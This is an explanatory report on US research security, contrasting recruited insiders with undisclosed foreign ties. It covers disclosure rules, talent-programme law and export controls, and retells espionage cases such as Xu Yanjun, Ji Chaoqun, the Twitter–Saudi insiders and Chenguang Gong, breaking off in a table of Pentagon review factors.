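# Detecting Recruited Insiders in Sensitive Research While Keeping Science Open

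## What is a recruited insider, and what is merely an undisclosed tie?

Research security means the rules and practices that protect research from theft, misuse and hidden foreign influence. Universities, public funders, national laboratories and technology companies, including AI developers, practise some version of it. Much of the effort concerns people who already have lawful access, because a foreign government that wants unpublished work can ask, pay or pressure them to supply it.

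A recruited insider is a person with authorised access who knowingly serves a foreign government, its intelligence service or an entity acting for it, and hides this from their employer. An undisclosed tie is a foreign job, grant, contract or affiliation that a researcher was required to report but did not, whether through deceit or a mistake such as misreading a form. One person can fit both descriptions, but an undisclosed tie alone does not show that the researcher is working for a state.

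According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), no US statute defines research security; the definition comes from guidance that the executive branch issued under NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021. Before then, agencies mostly described the same worries as threats to research integrity, the older body of rules on honest conduct in science. The National Science Foundation's *Definitions* (2023), the government's shared glossary, also has an entry for "insider threat". That term is much broader than "recruited insider" because it includes harm that staff cause through complacency or by accident, with no foreign state involved.

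The stakes for institutions have risen in 2026. In October, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon had ordered thirty universities to examine their foreign partnerships, with their federal money at risk. In December, research organisations were warning NSF that its proposed limits on international partnerships could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States, according to *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026).

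### A ladder of cases

Anna Keller, a fictional battery chemist, works full time at an American university and holds a federal grant. Her story could take any of seven forms.

1. Open collaboration: Keller and a colleague at a foreign university run experiments together and publish the results under both names.
2. A reported foreign post: the foreign university pays her to teach there each July. She lists the post on her university's forms and in her grant application, and her dean approves it.
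3. An unreported foreign post: she teaches the same July course and leaves it off both forms.
4. A conflicting contract: she agrees to run a laboratory abroad for six months a year while drawing a twelve-month salary at home, and does not tell her American employer.
5. Theft for profit: an industrial partner has shared a secret electrolyte recipe with her group. She copies it and sells it to a rival company.
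6. Theft to benefit a state: she copies the same recipe for a foreign ministry's battery programme, without anyone there having asked her to.
7. Direction by an intelligence officer: a man she knows to be a foreign intelligence officer tells her which projects to join and which files to copy, and pays her.

| Case | University's rule | Funder's rule | Civil law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
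| Open collaboration | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Reported post | No breach | No breach, unless the post belongs to a barred programme | No breach | No breach |
| Unreported post | Breach | Breach | Possible, if a false statement brought in federal money | Possible, if she knowingly lied to the funder |
| Conflicting contract | Breach | Breach | Possible, on the same ground | Possible, on the same ground |
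| Theft for profit | Breach | Depends on the grant's terms | Breach: the owner can sue | Trade-secret theft |
| Theft to benefit a state | Breach | Depends on the grant's terms | Breach: the owner can sue | Economic espionage |
| Direction by an officer | Breach | Depends on the grant's terms | Depends on what she takes | Acting as a foreign government's agent, plus any theft |

Talent recruitment programmes are state-backed schemes that offer researchers abroad money, posts or laboratories, often under contract. US law calls the barred ones malign foreign talent recruitment programmes. Under the NSF definition, a programme is malign only if it meets two tests. First, its terms must include something objectionable, such as a duty to hide the arrangement or to hand over unpublished work without permission. Second, its sponsor must be in a "country of concern" (China, North Korea, Russia, Iran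 or another that the State Department names) or on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions that it says engage in problematic activity towards US-funded research.

Civil liability comes mainly from the False Claims Act, under which institutions pay damages for false statements made to obtain federal money. A researcher's omission can therefore cost both the researcher and the university money.

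Two neighbouring sections of the criminal code separate theft for profit from theft to benefit a state. For ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section replaces both requirements with one, that the thief intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The maximum rises to fifteen years and a $5 million fine. The section does not require that a foreign official requested the secret, so Keller can commit economic espionage without having been recruited. If she acts under a foreign intelligence officer's direction, that can be a crime before she takes any secret, because a separate statute forbids acting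 in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General.

### Conflicts of interest and conflicts of commitment

Most of what universities find lies in the middle of the ladder, where they rely on two older concepts, conflict of interest and conflict of commitment, that apply to domestic and foreign ties alike. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a researcher's work or decisions. The NSF glossary's definition is narrower, covering only financial interests, including those of a spouse or dependent children. A conflict of commitment arises when outside duties take time or loyalty already owed to the main employer. The glossary also includes obligations to share information improperly with others or to withhold it from the employer.

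A university can manage a financial conflict of interest by having someone else oversee the study, but a conflict of commitment, in which a researcher has promised the same working time to two employers, requires a change of contract. When NASA (2023) drafted a conflict-of-interest policy for its grants, commenters objected that it mixed the two, and the agency removed every reference to conflicts of commitment.

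*Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021) gives real examples of both recruited insiders and undisclosed ties. Michael Lauer then oversaw grants to outside institutions at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In one of his anonymised cases, a scientist owned most of a foreign company, valued at $20 million, that sold products derived from his NIH-funded work, and he ticked "no" when his medical school asked about financial interests. Another scientist held a twelve-month job at an American medical school and a six-month contract at a foreign university, where he had more than $500,000 a year in research support. He had his NIH proposal translated, used it to win a foreign grant, and then told NIH that he had no new support to report. His American school refunded more than $1 million.

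### Why one kind of evidence does not prove the next

Each more serious case requires proof of a fact that the milder ones do not. A foreign address on a paper shows an affiliation, but an investigator must check the disclosure forms to see whether the researcher reported it. If the researcher left it off, the form does not show why. A contract abroad proves a duty to work there, but not that anything confidential left the laboratory. Download records may show that someone copied material without showing for whom. To prove that someone directed the researcher, an investigator needs evidence of the contact itself, such as messages, meetings, payments or instructions.

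The NIH figures illustrate the difference between an undisclosed tie and a recruited insider. By early June 2021 the agency had contacted 93 institutions about 214 scientists, and over 90% of the cases involved activities based in China. Lauer reported that 147 of the scientists had failed to disclose foreign grants and 119 had failed to disclose a talent programme, and some had done both. Institutions removed 118 from NIH funding, and 79 of those lost or left their jobs. By then, criminal or civil complaints had led to a $5.5 million False Claims Act settlement and two convictions, one for lying on grant applications and the other for a false tax return, but none for theft or spying. The tally was incomplete because most of the reviews were still open and some complaints were under seal. It also covered only people who had already drawn suspicion, so it can't be used to estimate how common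 such conduct is among scientists at large, though Lauer wrote that violators were a small proportion.

Security officials can fairly reply that a hidden tie deprives the employer of the chance to judge the risk, and that some talent programmes direct their participants not to disclose, according to the NSF glossary. Lying under questioning is also more incriminating than an omission. One of Lauer's scientists insisted that his foreign award was "just an honor" after his school had found the signed contract. That is good reason to investigate him further. The contract and his denial prove that he concealed a job and was willing to deceive, but they don't show whether he took anything.

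Complete disclosure does not clear anyone either, because a careful intelligence service would prefer a source whose forms are in order. An employer that uses undisclosed ties as a test for recruited insiders will miss those who disclose everything. It will also flag innocent people, who can easily outnumber the recruited insiders it finds when only a tiny share of the people screened are recruited.

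### Why research is a hard setting

Insider-risk monitoring, watching how staff use data, systems and buildings for signs of theft or coercion, works best where normal behaviour varies little. In academic science it varies widely. Researchers travel, take second appointments, and host visiting scholars and students whose pay comes from elsewhere. A bank can treat a large file sent abroad as a warning sign, but in a chemistry department the same file may be a draft going to a co-author.

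Researchers also have to share their work to do their jobs. The Congressional Research Service explains that scientists regard free exchange as integral to vetting ideas and replicating results. Federal policy has also favored sharing, with agencies under orders to make publications from funded research, and the data behind them, free to the public without delay. In March 2025, the United States had nearly 60 bilateral science and technology agreements in force. Over 20% of its science and engineering workforce was born abroad, so a rule that treats foreign connections as suspect affects a large share of that workforce.

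The FBI sees the same openness as a vulnerability. In 2011 it warned that foreign adversaries had been exploiting the freedom of American campuses for many years. In 2015 it added that theft from a university can make years of work obsolete and is in effect theft from whoever funded that work.

### Fundamental research and NSDD-189

The American settlement between these views dates from the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied how US technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found that a great deal of technology had leaked by many routes, and that universities and open scientific communication were a "minor contributor".

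President Reagan built on that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the funding agency should use classification, and should decide whether to classify the research before it makes the award. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

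That last clause matters because export-control law is statute. At the time, the article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, expressed academic relief at the directive but warned of a loophole in it. The White House was also cautious. It said Eastern Bloc intelligence services had made university and federal laboratory research a "small but significant target", and the directive acknowledged that the problem might grow as universities drew closer to industry.

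NSDD-189 remains in force. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises universities, describes the directive's premise as under pressure in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). In its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House describes American research as open but plans to bar "high-risk entities" from receiving fundamental research money.

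### When showing something counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civil and military uses. Its rules also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". BIS counts it as a release if the person learns the technology by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange, so a laboratory tour can qualify.

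Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Whether the university needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. The rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or US permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

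The fundamental research exemption frees much of university science from these controls. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the controls do not cover technology or software that comes out of such research if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check it for proprietary information the sponsor supplied. If the researchers accept wider limits on publication, they lose the exemption until those limits end. LBNL, the federal laboratory at Berkeley, tells its staff that accepting citizenship-based limits on team membership has the same effect. According to Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research*, federal funding does not by itself qualify a project, and the exemption generally does not cover equipment.

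The exemption covers the research results but not controlled technology used to produce them. If Keller's group uses a manufacturer's export-controlled design for a coating machine, her foreign doctoral student can freely read the group's results, but the university may need a licence before showing him the design.

Export rules do not measure loyalty. An honest foreign student can trigger the deemed-export rule by looking at a controlled drawing. A recruited insider who is a U.S. citizen can study the same drawing every day, and would break export law only by passing the design to a foreigner or sending it abroad.

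### What publication leaves out

Most fundamental research is published, so a foreign government can get much of it from journals. A recruited insider supplies what journals lack. According to the NSF glossary, some talent programmes seek proprietary technology and software, unpublished data and methods, and intellectual property. Source code also belongs on this list because people can read and modify it, so the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that machines run.

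Transfers of know-how are harder to detect. A paper reports the procedure that worked, but seldom the ones that failed or the adjustments a technician makes by feel. Someone who has spent two years in the laboratory can take that knowledge with them without it appearing in any download log.

Research plans can be worth more than results. Grant applications describe what a group intends to do over several years, often with preliminary data, and reviewers see them in confidence. Lauer described a scientist who sent confidential NIH applications to colleagues in China after signing a promise not to share them. The applicants had no way of knowing that he had passed on their ideas.

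Much of this material may not legally be a trade secret. US law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The industrial partner's recipe in Keller's laboratory would easily meet that test. A folder of unpublished measurements on a drive that the whole department can open might not, and an insider who sent it to a foreign intelligence service could escape the theft statutes, though not the law on foreign agents.

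## How are scientists and engineers recruited?

Foreign governments recruit people with access to research in two main ways. In the first, an intelligence officer tries to turn someone into a recruited insider by approaching them privately, often under a false name, and drawing them step by step into supplying material. In the second, a ministry, city or university advertises money and posts and invites people to apply. This is a form of hiring, and it becomes a security problem when recruits hide the arrangement from their employer or bring the employer's secrets with them.

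### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence services recruit in stages, which officers call the recruitment cycle. An officer first spots someone with access to what the service wants. He then assesses how much access they have, what they lack and how closely they follow their employer's rules. Next he cultivates them with favours, attention and small requests. When he thinks they will agree, he recruits them by asking for something they know they should not give. He then handles them by setting tasks, paying them, and arranging discreet ways to meet and pass material. James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, testified that all services follow the same process, according to *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on a Chinese intelligence officer.

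During assessment, officers look for a motive they can use, traditionally money, ideology, coercion or ego. For a scientist, ego often means a desire for professional recognition, which officers can easily offer through a lecture invitation. Universities with no connection to espionage send the same invitations and offer the same travel expenses, so the early stages of recruitment are hard for the scientist or the employer to recognise.

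### Xu Yanjun and the GE Aviation engineer

Xu Yanjun rose to deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, where he was responsible for obtaining foreign aviation technology. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited experts from companies such as Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran to lecture in China. He posed as "Qu Hui", an official of a provincial science association. Before each visit he briefed Chinese aviation specialists on the technology he wanted. The specialists met the guest, then judged how valuable the information was and whether to ask for more.

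In March 2017 an official at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics contacted a GE Aviation engineer through LinkedIn and invited him to speak. The engineer worked on the lightweight composite materials in GE's jet engines. The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023) gives his reasons for accepting. He had once hoped to be a professor and felt honoured. He had grown up poor and was the only one of his generation in his village to go to college. The trip would also let him attend a nephew's wedding and a class reunion.

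He knew GE would refuse permission, so he did not ask. He warned his host he could not discuss GE's proprietary work, but he downloaded five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer without authorisation, to save time on his slides. When a student at the talk asked about the structure of a material, he declined to answer. His host gave him $3,500 in cash for his travel and the lecture, and "Qu" gave him tea, joined him for dinner and told him he could come back to give more talks.

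By then Xu had spotted, assessed and begun to cultivate the engineer, who had hidden a trip, taken files and accepted cash. An officer could later have used all three as leverage. The engineer was still not a recruited insider, because he did not know he was dealing with an intelligence service.

FBI agents interviewed the engineer in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute. From then on he wrote to Xu at the FBI's direction, so the rest of the case is good evidence of Xu's methods but can't show what the engineer would have done alone. Xu asked him for a directory of the files on his computer, then to bring his work laptop to a meeting in Europe with the files copied onto a separate drive. Olson testified that with this request Xu moved into "the producing stage". In April 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu, who was carrying blank memory cards and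 $7,000 in envelopes.

Xu argued in his defence that he wanted only open information. The jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and the judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence, pointing out that someone collecting open information would not need an alias, a cover story and a meeting place out of sight of the engineer's colleagues.

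The FBI's interest in the engineer's trip exposed Xu, but the court did not explain what prompted that interest. Agents searched Xu's email on 16 October, about two weeks before they searched the engineer's home, so the lead did not come from the engineer's own account.

### Ji Chaoqun and the eight background reports

The search of Xu's email led agents to his iCloud account, where messages exposed Ji Chaoqun, a student at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. The FBI's complaint against Ji, *United States of America v. Ji Chaoqun* (Justice Department, 2018), reconstructs his recruitment from those messages and from what he told an undercover agent.

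Ji said he had met one of Xu's colleagues at a recruitment fair while he was studying in China. The recruiters said only that they represented a "confidential unit". Another officer took him to dinner in Beijing and told him stories about Communist spies inside the rival Kuomintang in the 1920s. In December 2013, home from his first term in Chicago, Ji took a train to Nanjing to meet Xu, who posed as a professor. Xu gave away his cover by asking Ji to post his used train tickets to an address that Chinese websites list as the Jiangsu state security department. The FBI thought Xu needed the tickets to claim his expenses.

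The assignment Xu is known to have given Ji was small. In August 2015, Ji bought background reports on eight people from American websites that sell them to the public, and emailed them to China under the subject line "Midterm test questions". Ji said he paid about $700 and got back about $1,000. Xu said he asked Ji to buy the reports because paying from China was inconvenient. The FBI believed Xu also wanted to avoid leaving a payment trail and to test how Ji carried out a task.

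All eight were naturalised US citizens born in Taiwan or China who worked in science and technology or had recently retired from it. At least seven had worked for defence contractors with security clearance. The FBI concluded that Xu's service was considering them for recruitment, so Ji was helping it identify potential sources.

According to the FBI, Chinese services concentrate on ethnic Chinese because of shared language and culture. That describes whom officers approach, not who agrees. The complaint doesn't accuse any of the eight of wrongdoing, yet an employer that treated Chinese ancestry as a warning sign would have suspected all of them. The New York Times also warned that Beijing's attempts to recruit from the diaspora expose its members to unfair suspicion of disloyalty.

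No employer could have caught Ji by monitoring its files, because he had taken nothing secret. Official vetting also missed him at the time. He joined the US Army Reserve in 2016 under a programme for immigrants with needed skills, and on his security clearance form he denied any contact with a foreign government in the past seven years. He again did not mention the officers in an Army interview on 6 December 2017, two days before the FBI searched Xu's iCloud account. He later told the undercover agent that he hoped to do cybersecurity work at the CIA, the FBI or NASA, where he could access their databases, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*.

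In 2022 a jury convicted Ji of acting as a Chinese agent without notifying the Attorney General, of conspiring to do so, and of lying to the Army. It acquitted him on two counts of wire fraud, the Justice Department reported. In November 2024, before Ji and Xu had served their full sentences, President Biden granted them clemency to free three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

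### Saudi Arabia and two Twitter employees

Saudi Arabia used similar methods inside Twitter, where it wanted its critics' private details. The approach began with routine requests. In April 2014, a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news presenter's account, and Twitter gave the job to Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. A month later, a business council asked him to arrange an office tour for a group of Saudi "entrepreneurs". According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (2019), one of the visitors ran a charity for a member of the royal court, and Abouammo gave him his personal phone number.

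The official gave Abouammo a Hublot watch when the two met in London that December. Abouammo later advertised it for at least $25,000. Twitter required staff to report and return any gift worth over $100. Within a week of the meeting, he looked up the email address for a prominent critic's account, which had more than a million followers. The official eventually paid him $300,000, two-thirds of it through a relative's bank account in Lebanon.

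The FBI alleges that the same official recruited Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship. A Saudi marketing executive, Ahmed Almutairi, had dinner with Alzabarah and received his CV. In May 2015 Alzabarah flew to Washington at the request of the royal's office and stayed less than twelve hours. A week later, according to the complaint, he began opening private user data that his job gave him no reason to see. By November he had opened the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on one day in June. On 6 June he looked up four users, and the same day the official saved a note about them that included one man's IP address and last login time.

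Alzabarah's private notes, which the FBI found in his Apple account, show that he had several motives. He wondered whether he could claim a reward the Saudi government had announced, and he wanted a permanent job that would secure his family's future. He had expected help with a problem his father had. He was also angry that other people had taken credit for his work, and wrote that the issue was "not purely financial". The notes describe no threats, but someone who relies on a government for his career and his father's welfare may find it hard to refuse its requests.

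The FBI did not state in the complaint what first exposed either man. Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015, almost six months after the day he opened accounts in bulk. He admitted opening them and said he had done it out of curiosity. Staff took his laptop and escorted him out. FBI agents watched him that evening, which suggests they were already interested in him. The next morning he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family, and he emailed his resignation on the way. Prosecutors charged him and Almutairi in 2019, but neither has been convicted.

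A jury convicted Abouammo, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that prosecutors had brought one of the charges in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The charge concerned an invoice he emailed to agents when they visited his Seattle home in 2018, to support his claim that the Saudi money was for consulting. The file had been created that same day. Prosecutors charged him in California with falsifying it, but the Court held that they should have done so in Seattle, where he made it. In *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the justices reversed the lower court's judgment and returned the case to it. They did not rule on whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

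### How talent recruitment programmes work

Talent recruitment programmes advertise for applicants. China has run them since the early 1990s, and in 2008 it published guidance for a national scheme, the Recruitment Program of Global Experts, better known as the Thousand Talents Plan. An FBI agent described the system in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Chenguang Gong* (2024), an affidavit written to justify the arrest of an engineer in California, and so emphasized the risks. According to the agent, China has more than two hundred such programmes, and the Chinese press reported in 2016 that they had recruited over 56,000 people.

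The programmes look for people with a degree from a prestigious university, experience in advanced foreign research and several years of work abroad. Candidates apply mostly by email, and recruiters in China and the United States help them improve their drafts. The Communist Party's Organisation Department does the final review.

| What recruits can receive | What contracts can require |
|---|---|
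| A salary from a Chinese laboratory or research organisation, often matching or exceeding their pay abroad | Work in China for a set period |
| For some, a signing bonus of up to $150,000 | Specified research, or a specified new company |
| For some, $450,000 to $750,000 over time to support research | In many cases, finding more overseas researchers for the team |

Some contracts also contain the kind of secrecy clause that can make a programme malign under US law.

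The effect of these terms depends on whether the recruit leaves the old job. A scientist who resigns and takes a post in China has changed jobs and mainly owes the old employer confidentiality, while one who keeps both jobs has a conflict of commitment and a reason to conceal it. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, for example, was convicted of lying about his ties to such a programme, not of stealing research.

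US officials regard the schemes as a channel for theft. The FBI agent argued that contracts often closely resemble, or even replicate, the recruit's work for an American employer, and that this shows a willingness to exploit that employer's knowledge and intellectual property. The similarity is weak evidence by itself, because people hire specialists to do what they are good at. A battery chemist who moves from Ohio to Texas will also do similar work. The agent's evidence about the application process is stronger. Applicants must document their past projects, and some recruiters have asked for material that they knew belonged to a company or needed an export licence.

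The argument in the participants' defense is that many did ordinary research for a second employer. By June 2021, none of the NIH cases had led to a conviction for theft or spying, which is consistent with that argument, although investigators may have missed some transfers of know-how.

### Chenguang Gong's applications

The engineer in the affidavit, Chenguang Gong, is one of the clearest examples of an applicant who went on to steal. He held both US and Chinese citizenship and designed chips for a series of American technology companies and the US subsidiary of an international defence contractor. In November 2013 he sent a plan to make high-performance converters to a contact who linked Silicon Valley with the Chinese city of Hangzhou. These chips turn analogue signals, such as radar returns, into digital data. His employer released a converter with the same main specifications six months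 later.

He submitted versions of the plan to Chinese programmes for years. Many of the programmes were local, such as a Hangzhou district's talent plan and a start-up competition in the same city. He told them that the converters determined the range and accuracy of military radar, and he listed US export controls on such products as one of his proposal's strengths. In 2019 the organisers of two events subsidised his trips to China. Afterwards he complained to a recruiter that he had heard nothing, even though he "took a risk" by coming while working for a military contractor.

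He and the recruiters carried on despite US scrutiny of the programmes. In 2020 he reached a later round of the Hangzhou competition and had an interview by video call. His presentation showed a sensor whose model number matched one of his former employer's products. He was still applying in March 2022, but he seems to have had little success. He told the FBI that he had never accepted funding, and in a 2021 email he wrote that the money on offer would not pay for a single photomask, a stencil used in chipmaking.

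In January 2023 a Californian defence laboratory hired an engineer to manage the design of infrared sensors that detect missile launches. The Washington Times (2024) identified the laboratory as HRL Laboratories. Over sixteen days in March and April he copied more than 3,600 files to three personal drives, half of them after he had accepted a job with an American competitor. Some were design libraries that he could move only by running scripts by hand, and his supervisor knew of no business reason for him to do so.

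HRL's network monitoring exposed him. Security staff searched his office on 26 April, found one of the drives and dismissed him that day. FBI agents later recovered HRL files from his home, along with thousands of documents from previous employers, but had not found the other two drives when they sought his arrest.

Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. In the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, prosecutors described the theft as the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. His applications to Chinese programmes support part of that description, because he offered them technology that closely resembled his employers' products. He also kept hundreds of files on the same kinds of product. The evidence about the HRL files is weaker, because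 the last application in the affidavit predates his job at HRL by ten months and the FBI did not report that any of those files reached China.

Prosecutors did not charge him with economic espionage. That charge can fail even after a jury convicts. In 2026, a court overturned the economic-espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, as Daily Journal's *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) reported.

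Gong's applications would have been hard for HRL to discover when it hired him. They were in his private email and on his own devices, which the FBI searched only after the company caught him copying files.

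## What must researchers in the United States disclose, and which ties are forbidden?

Chenguang Gong's applications to Chinese programmes were in a private email account that his employer could not search. American research funders cannot search such accounts either, so they require scientists who lead federally funded projects to list their posts and sources of support and sign a statement that the list is complete. These scientists must also stay out of certain foreign talent programmes. Over the past two years Congress and the agencies have also begun to forbid work with named foreign institutions, even when the researcher reports it.

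Suppose that Anna Keller, the fictional battery chemist, applies for two grants in December 2026, one from NSF and one from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. She still teaches a paid course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University each July, with her dean's approval. A doctoral student from that university is spending a year in her laboratory on a Chinese scholarship.

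### What Keller and her university sign

| Duty | Who must do it | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| List posts and research support on the standard forms | Keller | The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021; NSPM-33 |
| Certify that she is in no malign foreign talent recruitment programme | Keller, when she applies and every year afterwards | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022; agency rules |
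| Complete research security training | Keller | CHIPS and Science Act; agency rules |
| Certify that its researchers know and follow the talent-programme rules | The university | CHIPS and Science Act |
| Run a research security programme | Universities with more than $50 million a year in federal science money | NSPM-33; CHIPS and Science Act |
| Report large foreign gifts and contracts | The university | Section 117 of the Higher Education Act |

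NSPM-33 instructs federal agencies and does not bind Keller directly. Her duties come from the statutes and the conditions each agency attaches to its grants.

She fills in two forms, which NSF released for the whole government in November 2023. On the Biographical Sketch she lists her posts, including the July course. On the Current and Pending (Other) Support form she lists everything that supports her research, from any country and whether or not it has a cash value. This includes laboratory space, equipment, supplies, staff and students if they require a commitment of her time, so she probably has to list the visiting student even though his scholarship is not paid to her. She may not have to list her teaching pay there. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that applicants may not need to report foreign support unrelated to their research. The student will typically file nothing,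 because the forms are for senior staff.

These rules are newer than many of the ties they cover. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that in fiscal 2018 most agencies did not ask applicants about non-financial conflicts of interest. A scientist who did not disclose an unpaid foreign post that year may not have broken any funder's rule. Agencies have also adopted the standard forms at different speeds, and NIH postponed its adoption from the original date of May 2025.

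An administrator can prepare the forms for Keller, but only Keller can certify them. By certifying them, she acknowledges that a false statement or omission could expose her to prosecution, or to civil liability under the False Claims Act. In *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability*, Bell argues that these certifications move legal risk from universities to individual scientists, who have no training in the relevant law. Bell also thinks most inaccurate forms result from overwork rather than bad intent.

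Under the fiscal 2021 act, an agency can generally punish the university for Keller's omission only if the university failed to tell her about the duty to disclose, knew what she had left out, or is under her control or influence. This gives universities a good reason to send reminders, but less reason to look for omissions. The False Claims Act gives them more reason to look, because it also covers reckless false statements.

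If an agency finds that Keller knowingly left something out, it can reject her application, end her grant, bar her from funding temporarily or permanently, and refer her to its inspector general or the police. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, it can also ask for a translated copy of her Shanghai contract. Officials are supposed to weigh her intent, the harm done and whether she knew the rules.

Keller must also have taken research security training within the year before she applies. NASA added this requirement to its own forms on 5 August 2026, according to Marshall University's *NASA Research Security Training Requirement Effective August 5, 2026*. Her university's programme must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, and training in research security and export controls.

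Once she has the grant, Keller must update her list of support whenever the agency asks, and agencies differ in how often they ask. Since mid-2025, NSF has also required lead researchers to renew the talent-programme certification every year for awards made on or after 20 May 2024, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*.

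Section 117 concerns money that Keller may know nothing about. It requires universities to report to the Education Department any foreign source whose gifts or contracts are worth $250,000 or more in a year. The department enforced this much harder during the first Trump administration, according to the lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*. NSF has a separate foreign financial disclosure rule with a $50,000 threshold, and it is updating that rule in its draft grant guide, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. In July 2026, records showed that universities had received millions of dollars from foreign entities on government watch lists, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (2026). An investigator can use totals like these to identify a university to examine,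 but can learn little from them about what any one researcher has promised in return.

### When a talent programme is malign

The CHIPS and Science Act defines a malign programme by what participants must do in exchange for a benefit, and by who sponsors it. The benefit can be a salary, research money, free travel, an honorary title or help with a career. In exchange, the participant must do or accept at least one of these things:

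- transfer intellectual property, materials or unpublished data without authorisation;
- recruit other researchers or trainees into the programme;
- take a post, or set up a laboratory or company, abroad in breach of a US grant's terms;
- sign a contract that they cannot leave except in extraordinary circumstances;
- do work that limits their capacity to carry out a US grant or largely duplicates it;
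- win grants from the sponsoring government with the foreign institution as the recipient;
- leave their American employer or funder out of their acknowledgements;
- hide the arrangement from their employer or funder;
- take on a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches a US grant's terms.

A Chinese university automatically meets the condition about the sponsor, so whether Keller's arrangement is malign depends on her contract. An agreement to teach for four weeks in return for a fee is not malign. It would be malign if Shanghai Jiao Tong also required her to recruit colleagues into its visiting programme. Reporting it would then not be enough, and she would have to leave the programme or give up federal research money.

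The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names six programmes that the department considers a threat: the Thousand Talents Plan, the Hundred Talents Plan, the Changjiang Scholar professorships, the Pearl River and River Talents schemes, and Russia's Project 5-100. It also includes any other programme that meets the statutory test, so a researcher cannot rely on the names alone.

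The Act also bars agencies from using these rules to stop researchers from publishing, attending international conferences or advising foreign students, unless a listed institution or programme funds or organises the activity. The law generally lets university scientists join talent programmes run by friendly countries, but they must disclose them. Many federal research staff may not join any foreign talent recruitment programme.

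### How three funders judge the same ties

Congress gave the agencies no common method for deciding when a disclosed tie is dangerous. The stated purposes of the standard forms are to check whether applicants are qualified, whether they have time for the work and whether someone else is already paying for it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the forms don't mention security as a reason for collecting the information.

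NIH has mostly pursued researchers for failing to disclose information. It collects details of researchers' other support shortly before making an award. When its staff suspect that something is missing, they contact the university, which investigates its own employee.

NSF used to return some proposals without review because of security concerns. Its draft guide replaces that practice with a trial of a framework called TRUST, according to FASEB. NSF staff look at an applicant's current foreign posts and funding, any signs of non-disclosure, and whether the research has foreseeable national security uses. The last check matters because the other federal rules mostly concern scientists' relationships rather than their research.

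The Pentagon has the most explicit system. Since 2023, each military department and defence agency has had to run its own security reviews to common standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews for Universities*. Reviewers examine proposals that have already been selected on scientific merit, using the Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) sets out the matrix's four factors as follows.

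| Factor | Prohibited | Requires mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | Current participation in a malign programme | Signs of participation in the past five years, or co-authors who took part in that time |
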